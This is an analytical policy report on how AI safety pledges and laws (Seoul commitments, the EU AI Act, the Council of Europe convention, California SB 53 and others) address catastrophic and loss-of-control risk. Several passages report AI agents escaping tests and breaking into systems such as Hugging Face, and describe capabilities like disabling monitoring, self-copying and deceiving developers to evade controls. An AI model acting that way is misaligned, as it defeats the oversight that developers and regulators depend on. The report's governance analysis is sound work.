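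The Call sets no shared limit on risk, so it has no equivalent of the fourth Seoul clause. Stanciuc reports that the French Centre for AI Safety thinks the Call lacks enforcement power, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork and promise to establish a "common framework" for evaluation and risk management. Twenty-one months earlier, governments had left nearly the same task to the Paris summit.

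### How far companies have kept their pledges

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul pledges. The institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

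For its 2025 editions, the institute had independent experts grade each company on more than 30 indicators, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. In December 2025, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The grades combine many things and depend partly on the experts' own views, so they are better evidence of a company's general approach than of whether it has kept a particular promise.

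In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French organisation SaferAI published a study that checked twelve of the Seoul frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company could have reached 52 per cent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Outsiders therefore could not tell from most of the frameworks when the fourth clause should apply.

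Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour more directly for an earlier set of pledges, scoring 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, while the average was 53 per cent. On the promise to protect models from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company with strong security that said nothing about it would also have scored zero.

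None of these studies could test whether a company would follow its own risk threshold and stop a valuable model. That would require a model to reach the threshold and the company to admit that it had failed to reduce the risk.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to do so if a model's capabilities outran the safeguards the policy required, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

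Anthropic argued that a pause while "less careful actors plowed ahead could result in a world that is less safe", according to Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. Foxxe Labs adds that the change came after negotiations with the Pentagon, but this doesn't show that the negotiations caused it.

The argument can be correct, but the existence of rivals isn't enough to make it so. Suppose that in a given year Anthropic has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of two less careful rivals has a 2 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4.9 per cent. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to about 4 per cent, so the pause helps. The pause stops helping only if it makes the rivals sufficiently more dangerous. If each rival's chance rose to 2.5 per cent, the total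 would return to about 4.9 per cent. That could happen if they no longer had a careful competitor to match, or if Anthropic could not do useful safety research without the newest models. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Anthropic would have to demonstrate. Its case is weakest where the danger is an accident with its own model, since a pause would prevent that accident whatever anyone else did.

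A company's promise to pause only if it has a significant lead also protects the public much less than it seems to. Only one company can be ahead at a time, so if every developer adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

The revised policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that each company defines intolerable risk for itself and may consider what competitors would do anyway. If that reading is fair, every other signatory can rely on it too, and the strictest clause in any of these texts would rarely keep a company from developing or deploying a model.

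Anthropic changed the policy openly and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. A company that had never promised to pause would have attracted less criticism, because it would have had no promise to withdraw. The change hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but apparently Anthropic expected falling behind to do the company more harm.

### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

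Supporters of voluntary pledges can point to the EU, whose code of practice has made frameworks like those pledged in Seoul a means of complying with the AI Act. Companies that have published a framework would struggle to convince legislators that writing one is impossible. A company that keeps an expensive promise also has a reason to want a law that makes its competitors do the same, as Anthropic's requests for compulsory testing suggest.

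The EU's AI Act did not result from the companies' pledges. Member states gave it final approval, after three years of work, on the same day the companies signed in Seoul. The Act created a need for detailed rules, and the companies' frameworks then supplied some of the content. Where no law is coming, such frameworks can remain voluntary indefinitely.

Critics worry that governments use pledges as a reason to wait. Axios describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative, and the White House responded to the incidents of 2026 with another voluntary accord. The chemical industry's experience is also discouraging. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a gas leak killed thousands of people in India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing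 their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no penalties for members that did nothing, and the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call have none either.

Pledges probably delay a law most when a government has not yet decided whether to pass one, because ministers can present the signatures as an achievement. This is hard to prove, since nobody knows what those governments would have done without the pledges. In the United States, opposition to regulation might have prevented a federal law even if no company had signed a pledge.

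Macron's idea of making the Call's principles a condition of market access would give a pledge some legal force. The text that companies signed contains no such condition. Google and Meta have not signed, so governments would have to be willing to exclude their models, which would do some harm to local businesses that use them. A signature alone would also be a poor condition, since a company could sign without changing what it does. Governments would do better to require specific evidence, such as the results of an independent evaluation or a shutdown test.

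They do not seem ready for that. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. The EU makes AI rules jointly for its single market, which includes France, Finland and the Netherlands, and dpa-AFX reported that no EU official was on the list of participants.

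## Two binding European instruments: the AI Convention and the AI Act

A company that breaks a summit pledge faces no legal penalty, but two European texts create binding law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty addressed to states, and by late October 2026 it had not entered into force. The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of the most capable models, but no fine had been reported by December. Neither text mentions human extinction, though the AI Act comes much closer to covering it.

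### The convention's scope and the choice it leaves to states

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the AI Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties to the convention must ensure that activities in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private-sector activity, which includes nearly everything a frontier developer does, it must only "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary.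 The United States could therefore ratify the convention and argue that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 meets its obligation to address private-sector risks.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations that three signatories had made by October 2026. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The EU will use the AI Act to apply them to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, but its declaration does not mention companies that only develop or test AI systems. Ukraine will take other measures instead of applying the principles and obligations to companies.

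A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, although these must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the convention. The national security exception depends on the activity rather than the model, so it may exempt an intelligence agency's use of a model to look for software flaws even though the convention covers a bank's use of the same model for the same task.

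The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. It would therefore seem to cover a test from which an AI agent could reach a hospital's computers. As written, the convention covers badly contained tests more clearly than the AI Act does.

### Risk management under the convention

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm, and continue throughout the system's life. They must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", tests before first use. The explanatory report suggests giving independent auditors access for such tests, and adds that the duration and reversibility of harm also matter.

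Each party must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it judges, for itself, to be incompatible with human rights. Like the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI, this provision covers uses, so it does not require a party to consider a ban on training a dangerous model.

No provision of the AI Convention names existential or catastrophic risk. The preamble encourages attention to "wider risks and impacts", but its examples are health, the environment and employment. The best argument that the convention covers extinction risk is again that states have a duty to protect life. But a government that rates the probability of losing control of AI as close to zero need not take measures against it. The explanatory report also states that the convention does not regulate AI technologies as such.

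The closest reference to loss of control is in the report's commentary on Article 15. Where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that a system has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The passage applies to systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, such as a program that assesses benefit claims. The Council of Europe does not treat the commentary as an authoritative interpretation of the Convention.

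The convention requires each party to set up an independent national oversight body and report to a conference of the parties within two years. A party that neglected its obligations would face little more than embarrassment, because the convention gives no court the power to penalise a state and leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

### One ratification out of five

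The convention has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count towards those three. No EU country has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. If the last one needed arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

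China did not take part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if it is invited with the consent of every party.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing and can put off the domestic work. Portfolio adds that a signature has some legal effect, because a signatory that has not yet ratified the treaty must not act to defeat its purpose. It suggests that governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which could gradually build shared expectations about what the convention requires. The obligations concerning private companies can hardly deter them, since a state can meet those with voluntary measures.

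### Which models fall under the AI Act's strictest duties

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety or "the society as a whole". Human extinction would qualify if it were foreseeable. The Act's preamble also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken from the non-binding Bletchley Declaration.

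The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes a model to have the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Engineers often estimate this number as six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

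Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. By the same estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, needed only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, although it rivalled leading models of the time. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, but the Commission decides.

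### The duties step by step

The Act calls the company that develops a model and places it on the market a "provider", which for frontier models usually means the developer. Once a model counts as having systemic risk, the developer must do the following:

1. Notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends.
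2. Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, for example by getting around its refusal to help with a cyberattack.
3. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
4. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".
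5. Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The list contains no explicit duty to stop. A developer must reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain, how many tests the developer must run, or how many days it has to report an incident. The Act leaves such details to a code of practice.

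### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the legal duties it covers apply either way. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

The code's safety and security chapter develops the kind of framework that companies had promised in Seoul. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

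- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The chapter lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and self-improvement among the causes of loss of control. The code therefore requires signatories to assess recursive self-improvement, which Volker Türk wants companies to limit, but does not forbid it.

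For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For loss of control, a company might put a model in the first tier if it can disable monitoring software when told to, and in the second if it can also copy itself to another company's servers. The company then decides which safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each tier, and adds a safety margin in case it missed something in testing.

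A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and may have to restrict or withdraw it. Like the Seoul commitments, the code makes no exception for competition.

The company again decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but it must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model justifying the decision to proceed. Officials can question that reasoning and, since August 2026, can threaten to fine the company. This oversight is the main improvement on the Seoul commitments. The code still provides no common figure for acceptable risk.

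### External evaluation and incident deadlines

Signatories must normally let qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to running their own tests. They do not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception saves work on small updates, but it relies on the signatory's own judgement that the new model is no more dangerous.

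Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. The code requires outside testing more clearly, but Meta did not sign it and could try to satisfy the law with thorough tests of its own. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, which overstates what the law says.

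The code also specifies what "without undue delay" means:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Allowing more time to report a death than a cyberattack makes sense because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

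Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring could discover an intrusion three months late and still report it on time. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The deadlines ensure prompt reporting only if the developer monitors its models well, which an outsider would have to check separately.

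### Who signed the code

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had more than two dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright.

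Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act has no exact counterpart to the promise not to continue *developing* a model with unacceptable risks. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories either. The Commission warned companies that hadn't signed to expect more requests for information, so refusing may create more paperwork than it avoids.

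### The Commission's powers and the first requests

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, can demand documents and information. It can also require access to a model's source code and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can demand safeguards. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall applies only to the EU market.

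The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, such as a start-up that has spent heavily on a powerful model and sold little. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

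The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Punto Informatico reports that on 9 October, Virkkunen called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts, including Yoshua Bengio, about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

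Days later, Virkkunen disclosed in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that these went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Office was not satisfied with the documents they had volunteered about their escaped agents. On 6 November it asked both companies more specifically how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved, ECO reports. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

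In December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Some reports had prematurely described the October requests as an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission had announced no breach of the Act by then.

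### Models that never leave the company

The Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A developer could train a very capable model, use it only for its own AI research and argue that it has no obligations to the Commission. This is a serious gap for existential risk, because a company's most advanced model may do its most dangerous work in that setting. The exclusion also affects the Commission's first cases, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

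According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This fits the Act's wording poorly, because a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it to others commercially, and an agent that breaks into a server is not supplying a model to anyone.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points to another possible route, since the research exemption does not cover tests in "real-world conditions". But the Act defines these as tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape would hardly count.

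The wording of the risk assessment duty gives the Commission a better argument. As quoted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the duty covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. A developer that sells a model in Europe could therefore have to answer for how it managed the risks of developing that model. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

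This argument works best for models that are already on sale or eventually reach the market. The Commission has asked which models were involved, and the answer may decide whether it has a case. If the agent ran on a version of a model that Europeans could already buy, the developer would find it harder to rely on an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. The exemption would probably protect the company if it never released the model. If a company challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

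The EU could close the gap by applying the duties to any model that a company trains or uses in the EU and that exceeds a compute threshold. This would still not cover a model that an American company trains and uses only in the United States.

### Enforcement against American and Chinese companies

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The large American developers also have European customers and subsidiaries, so the Commission can collect a fine without help from an American court. Google fought a €2.4 billion competition fine from 2017 until it lost its last appeal in 2024. The case shows that the EU can win against a very large American company, but AI can change a great deal in seven years.

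Political pressure may protect these companies more than the law does. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, where Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission can choose whether to fine a company and how much, so it could let a case drag on during a trade dispute. An information request carries much less political risk, and the Commission can still learn something useful from the answers.

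A developer could also leave the EU market. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans would lose the product, while the company could continue training models that might harm them anyway. Defenders of the Act can reply that few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people. A developer that improves its security or testing to satisfy the Commission usually protects people elsewhere too, since developers tend to train one model for many countries.

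The Act is harder to enforce against Chinese developers. They may have few assets in the EU, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an EU fine. Many publish open models that anyone in Europe can download. The Act exempts open models from some duties, but not from those on systemic risk. Reports of the Commission's enforcement up to December 2026 name no Chinese developer.

The Commission would have more success with businesses in Europe that use these models. Under its guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes over the developer's duties. National authorities have also used other laws. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, although the company maintained that it did not operate in Italy. These measures can limit what Europeans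 use, but they do not let the Commission inspect training runs in China.

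## National and state law: the United States, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell their models in Europe, so domestic law has more influence on what happens in American and Chinese laboratories. In the United States, that law comes from the states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. By December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law, and the White House had obtained only a voluntary accord with six companies. South Korea requires risk management for very large models but sets low fines. China's binding rules are mostly about content.

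### Which developers SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model with a trillion parameters would exceed this threshold after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 per cent of that number of operations.

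A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the law. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

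### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
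- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The last item brings loss of control into the legal definition. The definition also covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its release, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the law before it is released.

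Deaths and serious injuries count together. If an agent attacked a hospital's computers without being instructed to, killing 40 patients and seriously injuring 15, the total of 55 would be enough. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in separate conversations over a year, the cases would probably not count as a single incident. A disinformation campaign that ruined an election without hurting anyone would not qualify.

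The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Much of the military use of AI is therefore not covered, as in the UN texts. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could have found in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

The statute does not mention human extinction. Extinction would meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the statute treats it no differently from an accident that seriously injures 51 people. A developer can leave extinction out of its planning if it considers the risk too remote to be "foreseeable and material".

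### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from internal use of the company's models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

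These topics resemble the Seoul commitments, but SB 53 in effect turns a company's pledges into legal duties. If a company's framework promises not to release a model above a certain threshold and the company releases one anyway, California can fine it. But the company chooses the thresholds, and the statute does not require it to promise a halt. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking SB 53.

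When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report need only contain basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it used none, it can simply report that.

Large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public does not see these assessments. The summaries give officials some information about models used only inside the company, which the EU's AI Act arguably does not cover.

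A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds:

1. theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

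Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count as a reportable incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 relies on employees to reveal what companies do not disclose. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If such an employee loses her job and shows that her disclosure probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report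 concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. That law may not help her, because training a dangerous model is not in itself illegal.

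The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no penalty under it if they don't.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the internal risk assessments confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions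 of the California Attorney General". The criticism is fair, because the statute gives no official the right to enter a laboratory or test a model. Its main contribution is to make companies put their plans in writing and make it risky to lie about them.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act closely follows SB 53 and omits the prohibition. Hochul had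 a point, since "unreasonable risk" would have left a developer guessing what a court would accept. But the legislature could have defined the term more precisely instead of dropping the only rule that could have stopped a release.

New York's RAISE Act remains distinctive for its supervisor, an office that the state is creating in its Department of Financial Services to run the act. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it could adapt some details to new technology without waiting for the legislature. According to IRMI, it will also publish an annual report from 2028, which may recommend changes to the act. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

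Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as DLA Piper (2026) reports. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor examine their risks and safeguards every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

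This is independent verification backed by law, but it has two weaknesses. The developer presumably chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no agreement yet on how to audit a company's precautions against losing control of an AI agent.

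Illinois sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York and requires developers to notify both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that may help supply what Illinois lacks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, which will require the organisations to have suitable expertise and credible methods. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

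Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. California will therefore approve auditors without requiring audits, while Illinois will require them but have no comparable system for approving auditors. The two systems could work well together if Illinois accepts auditors on California's register. A register also makes it easier to detect an auditor who passes everyone, because officials can remove that auditor and customers can see the removal.

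On its own, SB 813 depends on companies wanting a certificate. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might require a certificate, and an insurer might charge less to insure a certified model. But developers that fear the result can choose not to apply, and the most careless have the most reason not to.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

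1. controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical threats. The companies also pledged to stop their models from breaking into computer systems, or otherwise gaining access to them, in ways nobody intended. That pledge was clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The wording is more demanding than SB 53's list of incidents because it applies even if nobody is hurt.

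The accord is a pledge and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. A company that reliably reviewed only 1 per cent of its agents' actions, as it had planned to, could therefore pass the audit while missing most of what its agents do.

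State law may unintentionally give the accord a little force. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, California's attorney general could sue. But a company that did nothing and made no such claim could not be sued on this ground. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, which will make it harder for them to oppose a bill that does so.

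### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has spent more effort on limiting state AI laws than on replacing them. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53 regulates AI development. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that conflicting state laws were already invalid.

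None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)), and the frontier safety laws have survived them so far. In April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit may still have had an effect, since other states may write weaker laws after seeing Colorado sued.

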